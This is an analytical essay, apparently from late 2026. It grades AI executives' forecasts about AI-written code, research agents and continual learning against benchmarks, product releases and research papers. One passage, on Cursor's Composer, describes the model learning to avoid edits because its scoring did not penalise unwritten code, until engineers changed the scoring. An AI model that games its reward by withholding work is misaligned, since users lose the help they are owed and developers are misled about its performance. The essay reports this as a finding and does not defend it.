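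The forecast has since become much closer to the truth. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reported in January 2026 that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders' figure of "90% or more" includes scripts and experimental code, according to a footnote. The merged-code figure somewhat understates Claude's share, because the company can't trace every line and some of the code not credited to Claude is machine-generated too. By share of merged code, the usual measure, Anthropic had therefore not clearly reached 90 per cent after 14 months, more than twice the longest period Amodei had allowed. The blog Daring Fireball had saved the forecast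 for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in *Claim Chowder* (2026) called it not exactly right and too facile.

Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. He took "three to six months" to imply a chance of about 65 per cent within six months, which left 35 per cent for a later date. He guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which means giving slightly more than twice as much probability to a miss, or just over 70 per cent. This is a modest penalty that one good forecast could offset. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei hadn't plainly admitted the miss. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even about simple facts at his own company, but he does trust precise claims in Anthropic's official documents.

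Even a correct figure would have been weaker evidence about productivity than many listeners assumed. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, used standard economic models to estimate the real gain in output at 2.75 to 2.91 times if all code is alike, and 2.33 to 2.66 times if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code. Both ranges could still be too high, since AI may write wordier code than people do, or code that hardly anyone needs.

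### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

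Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The definition is also undemanding, because someone other than the AI chooses the task and supervises the work, and there is no minimum success rate.

OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A more relevant figure comes from an AI classifier that judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Even for tasks of four to eight hours, which is still short of a few days, more than half of the successes over the preceding six months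 needed at least one human intervention.

These figures don't refute the claim, because a human intern also needs help. They would refute a stronger claim, such as one that the system usually completes a day's research unaided. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the intervention rate, which critics could use to assess the claim. But the announcement is only weak evidence that Altman correctly forecast the state of AI eleven months ahead, since a weaker system might also have met the definition. A developer could likewise announce that it had solved continual learning, using a definition that a weaker system might also meet.

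### Do some kinds of forecast do better?

| Kind | Right | Wrong | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own goal | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Research problem | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Effect on work and the economy | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| General ability | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Company goals appear to have been more accurate than economic forecasts, since two of the three scored goals were right and neither of the two scored forecasts was, but five cases are too few to establish a difference. If the type of statement had no effect on accuracy, both correct statements would still be company goals 30% of the time by chance.

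Combining rows makes the pattern look stronger. Five of the seven forecasts about goals and general ability were right, compared with none of the four about research and the economy. A split this complete would occur by chance about once in 22 times. But few people would have grouped the forecasts this way before seeing the results, and the calculation is sensitive to individual verdicts. If we count the research intern forecast and Amodei's 2023 forecast as misses, the probability that research and the economy would have no successes by chance rises to about one in five.

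There are better reasons than the table to expect AI leaders to forecast their own companies' products more accurately than economic effects. A company can move staff and computing power to meet its own goal, and it decides when to announce success. Whether an economic forecast comes true depends on thousands of other firms. Weil and Altman, both speaking for OpenAI, made forecasts about the same technology in the same month. Weil expected ChatGPT to start doing things like filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, and OpenAI released agents that attempted such jobs in January and July 2025. Altman expected agents to change what companies produce, and Newport concludes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that they didn't. Intelligibberish rates Altman's forecast a little more favourably, giving it four out of ten because some companies did use agents, but cites a finding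 by the research firm Gartner that 74 per cent of companies still struggled to move AI beyond trials.

In May 2026, Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact because he had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, also cites a Yale Budget Lab finding that neither the mix of occupations nor the length of unemployment in exposed jobs had changed significantly since late 2022. Broad figures like these can hide losses among the youngest workers, so Altman may have conceded too much. His admission is still useful evidence that he sometimes compares his forecasts with what happened.

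Continual learning is a research problem, and the table contains only one optimistic forecast about a research problem, Suleyman's, which missed. A forecaster who initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely for such forecasts should now expect a rate of about 33 per cent. There would still be a 1 in 20 chance that the true rate is above 78 per cent. The miss is therefore a reason for some caution, but it is far from enough to show that leaders' forecasts about research problems are usually wrong.

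More of these forecasts can be checked soon. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive in 2026 "for sure", if not sooner. Anthropic expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, and Greenblatt worries that the company will admit a miss late or not at all. Douglas called it "near guaranteed" that models will be able to automate any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028. Douglas's unqualified prediction about continual learning in 2026 may partly reflect this habit of speaking very confidently.

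### Hindsight, wording and selection

People remember their own forecasts as better than they were. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. The students later tended to recall giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Amodei says that AI has advanced roughly as he expected, and that in 2019 people like him predicted models would be earning billions of dollars within five years. He may be right, but listeners can check only forecasts recorded at the time.

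Vague wording causes a different problem, because the scorer has to choose a meaning after learning the result. Altman said that agents "may" change companies' output in 2025. If he meant a 40 per cent chance, he thought they probably wouldn't, and the table is unfair to him. The same problem applies to the second half of Amodei's forecast about code, where many reports left out the word "may".

A forecast can be hard to check even when it includes a probability. In 2023 Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help people carry out large biological attacks, and said the odds might be 50-50. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out such a danger. If no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong or the precautions may have worked.

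Collected forecasts are not typical either. Taylor graded 12 forecasts about 2025 and found one correct and one partly correct. Most of the others overestimated progress, but Taylor notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* is more selective, listing 44 failed predictions by 30 people and no successes. It can show how forecasts fail, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

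Press coverage can distort how accurate leaders appear even when reporters grade each forecast fairly. Suppose leaders make 100 forecasts and half come true. If journalists revisit 10 of the 50 successes and 30 of the 50 failures, only a quarter of the forecasts readers see revisited will have been right. Amodei's forecast about code is famous partly because it had a short deadline that visibly passed, while people have largely forgotten his 2023 remark about hour-long conversations.

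Journalists can also report a forecast as failed while it is still open. Rogelberg writes that Altman and Amodei are "admitting they were wrong" about jobs, and that Amodei once claimed AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs. Amodei's warning, from May 2025, was about half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs within one to five years, so its deadline is 2030. In the newer remark that Rogelberg quotes, Amodei describes people becoming ten times as productive at the tenth of their job that AI can't do. This is more hopeful than his warning, but he doesn't say there that the warning was wrong.

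Forecasters who grade themselves can avoid some of these problems by publishing everything in advance. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has made 78 public predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them. It counts a prediction that comes true after its deadline as a miss, on the grounds that it must be possible for a forecast to fail by a set date. By that rule, Amodei's forecast about code remains a miss however much code Claude writes in future. Self-grading is still open to dispute. Marcus gave himself seven out of seven for 2024, including a prediction of no massive advance, although OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models that autumn.

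### Forecasters outside the companies

Research on expert judgement gives little reason to trust confident forecasters in general. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. They did only a little better than chance. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. The experts the media consulted most were less accurate than the others.

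Tetlock also recorded that experts often explained their failed forecasts by saying they had been nearly right, or that only the timing was off. Amodei's defence of his forecast about code resembles the second excuse, although later figures support that defence. The comparison with AI leaders is imperfect because Tetlock's experts had no control over the elections and wars they commented on, while Altman can decide when OpenAI releases a product.

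The classic study of AI forecasts is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because few of its forecasters had anything to measure, whereas today's have years of test scores and speak of dates one to five years away. Its results still suggest that expertise in building AI may not bring skill in predicting when it will arrive, especially when forecasters wait decades to find out whether they were right.

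Careful outsiders have also made large errors, but in the opposite direction, underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record on other questions. On average, the experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent, according to the institute's 2025 review. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. In 2026 the institute found from recent benchmark scores that the median expert on a newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

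So a sceptical outsider's estimate isn't automatically safer. The outsiders underestimated scores on tests with clear answers, which developers can train their models to pass, while Altman and Amodei overestimated how fast changes would spread through workplaces. A forecaster who takes a prior on continual learning from an expert panel therefore has some reason to raise it for the memory test set out earlier, which resembles a benchmark. There is less reason to raise it for the work test, which depends on performance in real workplaces.

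## Which continual-learning claims have come true so far

Altman's hope for memory and Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution were both about 2026, and as of early December neither has clearly come true. The leading products carry information from one conversation to the next, but some already did when Altman and Douglas spoke. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which an AI system got better at several jobs over months of work, and no frontier developer appears to have released a model whose weights are updated as people use it.

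### Longer inputs and saved notes

Anthropic's newest flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November and takes inputs of up to a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder, released in October, has the same limit. Some companies already offer two million, so neither model raises the maximum that fits in a single session.

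Fable 5.2's built-in knowledge stops at June 2026, and Anthropic says it won't retire the model before 9 November 2027. If the weights stay fixed, that knowledge will be about 17 months old by then, and anything newer will have to come from searches, documents or notes.

Notes that last from one conversation to the next are now a standard feature of AI assistants. Anthropic gave them to business customers in September 2025 and to individual subscribers soon afterwards. VICE's *Claude Can Remember You Now* describes this as Claude catching up with ChatGPT and Gemini. It gives the example of a user who mentions living in a small apartment and shouldn't later get advice about knocking down walls. Meta's Muse Wonder has a similar feature called Active Memory.

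When a conversation outgrows its context window, Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent Codex also automatically replace earlier parts with a summary. *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), a post on a programmer's blog, warns that the standard summary favours brevity and advises users to specify what it must keep. It also recommends keeping a hand-written file of project knowledge and reviewing it every quarter, because Codex prunes its automatic notes and keeps them for 90 days. Users who follow this advice do part of the learning themselves, because they decide what the product should remember.

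These features are all aimed at the memory level. No developer or outside tester seems to have published how often a product uses saved information when it is relevant and how often it does so when it isn't. The memory test requires both figures.

### Weights that change with use

News coverage from October to early December doesn't appear to include any frontier developer announcing a model whose weights learn from users' work, though it could have missed a trial with a few customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said it would store all traffic with models of that class for 30 days for safety purposes and would not train new Claude models on it. If the firm in the invoicing example used Fable 5, the bookkeeper's corrections could improve the agent's notes but wouldn't change the next Claude's weights. Solving catastrophic forgetting wouldn't change this, because the obstacle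 in that case is confidentiality.

Researchers still describe models as fixed after release. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) presents what its researchers believe is the first large language model to diagnose its own failures and edit the weights behind them within one conversation. After the edits, the 27-billion-weight model did significantly better on problems it had never seen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports writing 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts into already released models, as a separate file that an operator can remove. Both are research demonstrations, and recalling new facts is a much smaller achievement than improving at a job.

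Cursor comes closest to being an exception. It retrains its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on the suggestions that users accept or reject. It has used the same approach for its programming model, Composer, since at least March 2026. Daily Dose of Data Science, a site with machine learning courses, gives that month as the date of the announcement. Besides the small rise in edits that stayed in users' code, Jackson and colleagues report that users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3 per cent less time for a response. They give no margins of error, and a faster response doesn't show that the model has learned more about anyone's work.

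Their account also shows how much engineers still have to supervise. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because Cursor's scoring didn't penalise it for code it never wrote. The model was on course to stop editing almost entirely until Cursor noticed and changed the scoring. Most users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit, so the model gets frequent feedback. It would get feedback much less often in a job such as accounting, where a mistake may surface only at the end of the year.

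Composer therefore shows that a company can retrain a commercial model on live use several times a day. The *AI 2027* scenario has weekly or daily training starting no earlier than 2027, so Cursor got there early, though only for programming. But Cursor isn't a frontier developer, and its current loop can't pass the weight test, because a system must first pass the work test in three kinds of job and Composer does only one. All Composer users also share the same weights, so any one firm's corrections are a tiny part of what the model learns from.

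### Learning measured against a fresh start

The best evidence on the work level comes from *Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Berkeley, Wisconsin and the company Snorkel AI. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, using up to 15 exploratory searches for each. The database stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and its column names are deliberately obscure. An agent that works this out early needs fewer searches later, and its score is the share of searches it saves. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

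The researchers run each system through the sequence with its memory intact and also give it every problem as if it were the first. The comparison yields a score they call normalised gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{average score with experience} - \text{average score without}}{\text{highest possible score} - \text{average score without}}$$

If an agent averages 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent. Where the score is the share of correct answers, the agent has cut its errors from 60 per 100 to 45, which is also 25 per cent. The gain can therefore be compared with the pass mark at the work level, which is 25 per cent fewer errors than an inexperienced copy makes.

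The best system reached 25.4 per cent, plus or minus 3.6 points. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no memory software, only the full history of the task in its context window. The table shows the gain for three models with different kinds of memory. The notepad is a set of notes that the model revises as it works. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each problem.

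| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6% | – |
| The developer's own agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% | – |

The top score is an average over six tasks, whereas the work test requires a 25 per cent improvement in every job, so the score doesn't show that a system on sale in early 2026 had already reached the work level. Sonnet clearly learned in sales forecasting and in tracking radio signals, and experience stopped it from failing outright on many database questions. On the other three tasks (poker, an unfamiliar codebase and studies of disease outbreaks) it did about as well without experience as with it. Claude Code's gains were also uneven, at 65.1 per cent on sales, 43.6 per cent on the database and an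 average of about 9 per cent on the other four tasks. Each sequence has only tens of problems, which is too few to show whether an improvement would last for six months.

*Continual Learning Bench* concludes that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems, which is true of Sonnet but less clear for the other models. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did about as well as the full history, and with Gemini the notepad did slightly better, though the difference was within the margins of error. The table does show that a model with badly chosen notes can lose more than half of what it would otherwise have learned. The full history also has to fit in the context window, and a year of a firm's invoices and emails may be too long.

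The researchers also measured retention separately from learning. They measured retention by how well a system did on the first problem after the environment changed, when it had only old knowledge to rely on, and learning by how well it did on later problems, once it had feedback. Sonnet with a notepad retained the most but was slower to take in new information. Claude Code and Sonnet with its full history both adapted quickly. GPT-5.4 with its full history retained almost nothing useful across changes and had to learn again each time. An invoicing agent like this would adapt to a new accounting system after a few corrections but fail to apply old rules that still held.

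The newest models the benchmark tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and developers have released several generations since. It also tested no method that updates weights. Its figures are therefore a reasonable lower limit on what a late-2026 system could do, though newer models may not have improved on the three weak tasks.

### When experience helps and when it hurts

An agent's gains from experience depend heavily on how much its tasks have in common. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTCL* by comparing two kinds of task sequence in programming, online research and language reasoning. They designed one kind so that partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks would be useful later, while the other was an ordinary series with no such guarantee. Different memory designs performed similarly on the ordinary series, but the purpose-built one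 showed more clearly which designs took in new knowledge well. On the ordinary series and on tasks held back from the learning phase, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

This makes it harder to give a single verdict on whether agents learn at work. A bookkeeper's week is repetitive, like the purpose-built sequences, while a lawyer who takes on a different kind of dispute every month has work more like the ordinary series. A developer could therefore pass the work test in three repetitive jobs and fail it in three varied ones.

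How much an agent gains from memory depends as much on the model as on the job. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents 100 related subtasks in each of five fields and lets them write reusable skills as they go. Agents generally do better working through the subtasks in order than doing each one separately, but the benefit varies widely between models and fields. *SCLATE* (2026) ran the agent programs Claude Code, Codex and Hermes with ten models. It found that models differ greatly in how well they use the same memory, so part of a memory feature's apparent benefit comes from the model's ability to write and read notes.

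The newest of these tests has a headline figure that looks discouraging but is easy to misread. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. In one task, the agent lists the bug fixes missing from an old chip design, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, write patches, approve the chip's security and warn customers. The best system, Claude Code with the newer model Opus 5, passed 47.67 per cent of levels and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once.

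A low score here doesn't show that agents fail to learn, because the published comparison doesn't include a copy of the agent that starts afresh at each level. The score may only mean that the work is hard and the marking strict. A level has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them. An agent that met 97 per cent of criteria, with its failures scattered at random, would pass only about 44 per cent of the levels it attempted. Agents were also given a second chance after feedback, which typically added 5.3 percentage points. That gain measures how well an agent corrects its work when someone points out the problem, which it could do without remembering the lesson a week later.

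### Claude Fable 5 and a card game

Anthropic's own evidence of progress comes from Slay the Spire, a computer card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower and starts again from the bottom after losing. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that access to saved files improved the model's performance three times as much as it had improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

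The design is sound within its limits. Anthropic compared each model's play with and without the files, so a general improvement in card play shouldn't by itself explain the first result. That result also fits the independent finding in *SCLATE* that some models use the same memory much better than others. Anthropic took a small risk by publishing it, since anyone can repeat the test by buying the game and access to both models.

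But the announcement gives no scores and no number of games, so a reader can't tell how large the effect was. Anthropic's sentence would be true whether saved files raised Opus 4.8 from 20 points to 21 and Fable 5 from 50 to 53, or Opus from 20 to 30 and Fable from 50 to 80. The comparison of final acts is even weaker evidence about memory, because a model that plays better would get further even without notes.

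Anthropic may also have tried saved files in other settings and reported only the most impressive result. Slay the Spire suits written memory unusually well because its rules stay the same between attempts, so a good tip stays useful. Rules in an office change, as the database's did halfway through *Continual Learning Bench*. The result is decent evidence that Fable 5 takes better notes than its predecessor, and it should raise a forecaster's estimate for the memory level. It is very little evidence about whether the model would improve over six months at a job.

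### Could better notes be enough?

Someone who takes Amodei's side could reply that weight updates no longer matter. Every gain in *Continual Learning Bench* came from a model with fixed weights, and so did the improvement in Slay the Spire. Notes are also easier to inspect and correct. The bookkeeper can open the file, see that the agent has misunderstood the rule on laptops and fix the note, which nobody can do by reading a model's weights. If notes keep improving at this rate, a firm may never need weight updates.

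The evidence against this reply is that written memory has its own form of forgetting. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, note that a model can read only a limited amount of its memory at once, so old and new experiences compete for the space. An agent may have the right rule on file and still get the invoice wrong because it retrieved a different note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent that saves notes freely learns fast but accumulates duplicates and contradictions. After the firm raises its laptop threshold, for example, the file might contain both the old figure of 1,000 euros and the new one of 1,500. Saving less avoids this clutter but means the agent misses things.

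Better retrieval might solve those problems. A more worrying result is that agents often drew the wrong lesson in the first place, which a larger memory doesn't fix. In *Continual Learning Bench*, systems formed beliefs early, kept them after feedback showed they were wrong, and generalised from coincidences. No system found the hidden structure in the studies of disease outbreaks, although experts had confirmed that it was learnable.

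*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that notes are only the fast half of learning and need a slower process that turns experience into lasting knowledge. It also acknowledges that existing methods for the slow half reduce catastrophic forgetting without eliminating it, which weakens the case for weight updates. The failures of notes don't show that weight updates would succeed, and none of these benchmarks compared the two in a frontier model. Composer's habit of avoiding risky edits shows that a model can also learn a bad lesson in its weights, where it is harder to find and remove.

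So the measurements are evidence against the claim that today's written memory is enough for every job, but they don't show whether better notes will be enough. To find out, researchers could give two copies of one model the same months of work, let one keep notes while training the other's weights, and compare both with a fresh copy. A first step would be for other researchers to contribute weight-updating systems to *Continual Learning Bench*, as its team hopes they will.

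### The verdicts

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict in early December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on memory, by the memory test | 31 December 2026 | Undecided | Nobody has published the figures |
| Altman's "infinite, perfect memory", read literally | 31 December 2026 | Not met | OpenAI's own Codex prunes its notes |
| Douglas, at a loose memory level | 31 December 2026 | Met | Already true when he spoke |
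| Douglas, at the work level | 31 December 2026 | Not met, barring a late result | No published trial over months |
| Douglas, at the weight level | 31 December 2026 | Not met | No system has passed the work test |
| Amodei on solving continual learning | 28 February 2028 | Undecided | Over a year left |
| Amodei on the AI video editor | 28 February 2029 | Undecided | Over two years left |
| Patel on human-like learning in any white-collar job | 2032 | Undecided | Years left |
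| Karpathy on AGI in about a decade | About 2035 | Undecided | Years left |
| Amodei's "not as difficult as it seems"; Hassabis, Sutskever, Lambert and Sutton | None | Unscorable | No date, no testable event, or neither |

OpenAI could change the rating of Altman's claim from "undecided" to "met" by letting outsiders run the memory test on ChatGPT. Even if they ran it in January, it would be fair to count the result as long as they tested a version that was on sale in December.

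On its more substantive reading, Douglas's prediction should be scored "not met". That is very unlikely to change, because a six-month trial would have had to start by the end of June 2026 to finish by the end of the year. The weight test, which adds a three-month wait, would have had to start by the end of March. If such a trial is under way, its organisers haven't said so publicly.

This verdict rests more on missing evidence than on a failed test. His defenders could object that he never promised a published trial, and that some agent may be learning very well in an office where nobody is measuring it. That is possible, but people who work on the problem don't talk as if someone had solved it. *Continual Learning Bench* called it an open problem in June, and in October Sequoia Capital still described continuously learning agents as something Sutton's company hoped to build. Sutton and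 the benchmark's makers all have some interest in the problem staying open, so their word isn't decisive. The uneven scores are better evidence, because a system that improves at sales forecasting but not at all in an unfamiliar codebase hasn't solved continual learning in a way that would satisfy most employers.

About ten of the 24 months in Amodei's main claim have passed, and nothing in the 2026 results rules it out. The top average score on *Continual Learning Bench* was already around the pass mark, but his claim requires a system that reaches the mark in each of three jobs and holds it for six months. He also said the problem would yield mostly to scale, which is easy to check by testing later models. If Anthropic's newest models gain nothing on poker, codebases and disease studies, where Sonnet 4.6 gained almost nothing, that would count against him well before the deadline. For the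 claim to pass formally, outside testers would need to start their trial by the end of August 2027.

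## What the statements reveal about the route a developer favours

Amodei's forecast that Anthropic has a good chance of solving continual learning by early 2028 doesn't depend on any one method. But he and his rivals have also discussed methods. When they name a technique, outsiders can compare it with what the company publishes and sells long before any deadline.

### Anthropic and longer context

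When Patel asked about learning on the job in February 2026, Amodei first compared existing models' in-context learning to human learning at work. He called it only "a little weaker and a little short term", and said that a million tokens can be worth days of human learning. He then turned to continual learning, which he said Anthropic was also working on. He mentioned "a bunch of ideas" for it but named only one, "just to make the context longer", which would extend the in-context learning that models already do.

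Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in much the same range since, and that models get worse at using very long inputs. Amodei answered that this was an engineering problem with two parts, the first of which is training. A model trained on short inputs may show the decline Patel described when it is given long ones, so the developer has to train it on long inputs too.

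The second part is running the model. As a model reads, it computes numbers for each token and stores them in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every word it writes. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, needs about 131 kilobytes of cache per token at the usual precision. A million tokens for a single user would therefore fill 131 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100 chip. If a million tokens covers a week of work, six months takes 26 million tokens and 3.4 terabytes. These figures are rough, because larger models need more per token and developers have ways to compress the cache, but they show why Amodei talked about juggling memory between chips.

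*Continual Learning Bench* found that many agents drew the wrong lessons from their experience, and more chips would not necessarily help with that. Amodei also told Patel that he could no longer follow the technical details, although he had known them at the time of GPT-3. His remark about the plan is good evidence of how he, as Anthropic's chief executive, understands it, but weaker evidence that it will work.

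The company's products fit what he said. Anthropic sells context windows of a million tokens and lets Claude save notes, and neither changes the model's weights. Anthropic has also promised not to train new Claude models on traffic from Fable 5, which rules out one source of weight updates for now.

Amodei told Ross Douthat, a columnist for The New York Times, that safety might come from forgoing continual learning. The remark makes most sense if he meant weight updates, because a longer context leaves the tested weights unchanged. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer.

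This makes it less likely that Anthropic will be the first to release a model whose weights learn from each user. But it is far from a commitment, since Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning. Either the company is researching something it might decide not to release, or he meant different things by the term in the two conversations.

### OpenAI and learning in context

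OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the company's approach on the podcast Unsupervised Learning in more detail than Altman has. The interview took place in about March 2026, judging by the interviewer's remark that September was six months away. The interviewer said that a month earlier continual learning had been all anyone could talk about, that new laboratories were forming around it, and that some people had left OpenAI to work on it.

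Pachocki replied that he was "a little bit confused" by this movement. He said GPT-3 had excited researchers because such models could learn from the material in their context. OpenAI had scaled them up for that reason, he said, and used reinforcement learning to make them learn in context more efficiently. He called continual learning "really the thing that we're building" and didn't accept that the field was ignoring it. Asked whether more of the current kind of training was the best path, he said it had produced the most progress so far and that scale would bring a lot more, but that there were also "more ideas, more steps".

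Chiang, in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, reproduces the interview from a machine-made transcript whose exact wording is unreliable. In it, Pachocki says that OpenAI still believes "a bit less", presumably a mishearing of "the bitter lesson", the title of an essay by Sutton. But the link to in-context learning doesn't depend on one garbled sentence. Earlier in the interview, when asked whether companies should run their own reinforcement learning on their own data, Pachocki pointed to learning in context as a much more data-efficient way to teach a model, and expected it to get much better.

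His remarks on computing power support the same reading. OpenAI reserves a large share of its chips for the methods it considers most scalable, even when other experiments would make quicker use of them. When its managers set priorities, they ask whether they understand a method, whether it will keep improving with scale and whether it is a one-off. A new architecture with results only from small models would struggle to meet these criteria, while better in-context learning would meet them easily. How OpenAI allocates its chips is stronger evidence than a definition, because chips used for one method are not available for another.

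Altman's comments about memory are consistent with all this but add little. He was describing a product, and Pachocki said that OpenAI's research had increasingly separated from its short-term product strategy. An assistant could also keep a record of a user's whole life in its context or notes without changing its weights.

Pachocki uses the term very broadly. In his sense, GPT-3 was already a continual learner of a kind in 2020, though it doesn't meet the definition used here, because it lost whatever it had learned during a session once that session ended. OpenAI could therefore keep making progress on what he calls continual learning without ever building a model that retains anything from one session to the next.

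### Who speaks for Google

While he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis said that he wanted models to consolidate experience as the brain does, instead of relying on ever longer context. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that hardly overlap, so that a new memory doesn't erase an old one. The neocortex changes slowly and holds lasting knowledge. Consolidation stabilises fresh memories and gradually moves them from the hippocampus to the neocortex. A model that worked like this would eventually store new knowledge in its weights.

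ChinaTalk wrongly reported that Hassabis resigned from Google in August 2026. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026), he gave up the chief executive's job to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Bonk (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, also reports that he is staying. He therefore still has a stake in how Google's research looks, so a change in his estimates since August would be less revealing than if he had left.

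His remarks are also weaker evidence about Gemini, Google's main family of models, than his job title suggested. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking. They said he had increasingly passed the daily running of Gemini to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has now taken over his job at DeepMind. Hassabis's remarks from mid-2025 onwards about consolidation may describe the research he hoped for more than the model Google was building. A comparable remark from Kavukcuoglu would be more useful to a forecaster.

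### How Titans works

Google's papers come closer to Hassabis's idea than its products do. The first, *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google Research, changes the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer compares each token with every earlier one in its context, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. *Titans* restricts these comparisons to a stretch of the text and adds a small network, the long-term memory, whose weights change while the model reads. A third part stores general knowledge about the task in fixed weights.

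For each token the model produces a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to file under it. The memory tries to produce the value from the key, and the token counts as surprising if correcting the error would take a large change to the memory's weights. If $M_t$ stands for those weights after token $t$, and $S_t$ for the accumulated surprise, the update is

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

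The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the error on token $x_t$, so subtracting it reduces the error. $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the present surprise counts. $\eta_t$ sets how much earlier surprise carries over, which lets the memory also store what follows a surprising moment. $\alpha_t$ sets how quickly old content fades. The model computes all three values anew for each token.

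Suppose the memory has a single weight, which starts at zero and has to store the invoicing firm's laptop threshold of 1,000 euros. Suppose also that there is no carry-over or fading, and that $\theta_t$ is set so that each mention halves the error. The first mention moves the weight to 500 and the second to 750. If the firm then raises the threshold to 1,500, the next mention moves the weight to 1,125. The memory adapts fast, but for a while it gives a figure that was never the rule, and it keeps no record of the old threshold. A real memory has far more weights and can hold many associations, but it also has to fit them all into a fixed space.

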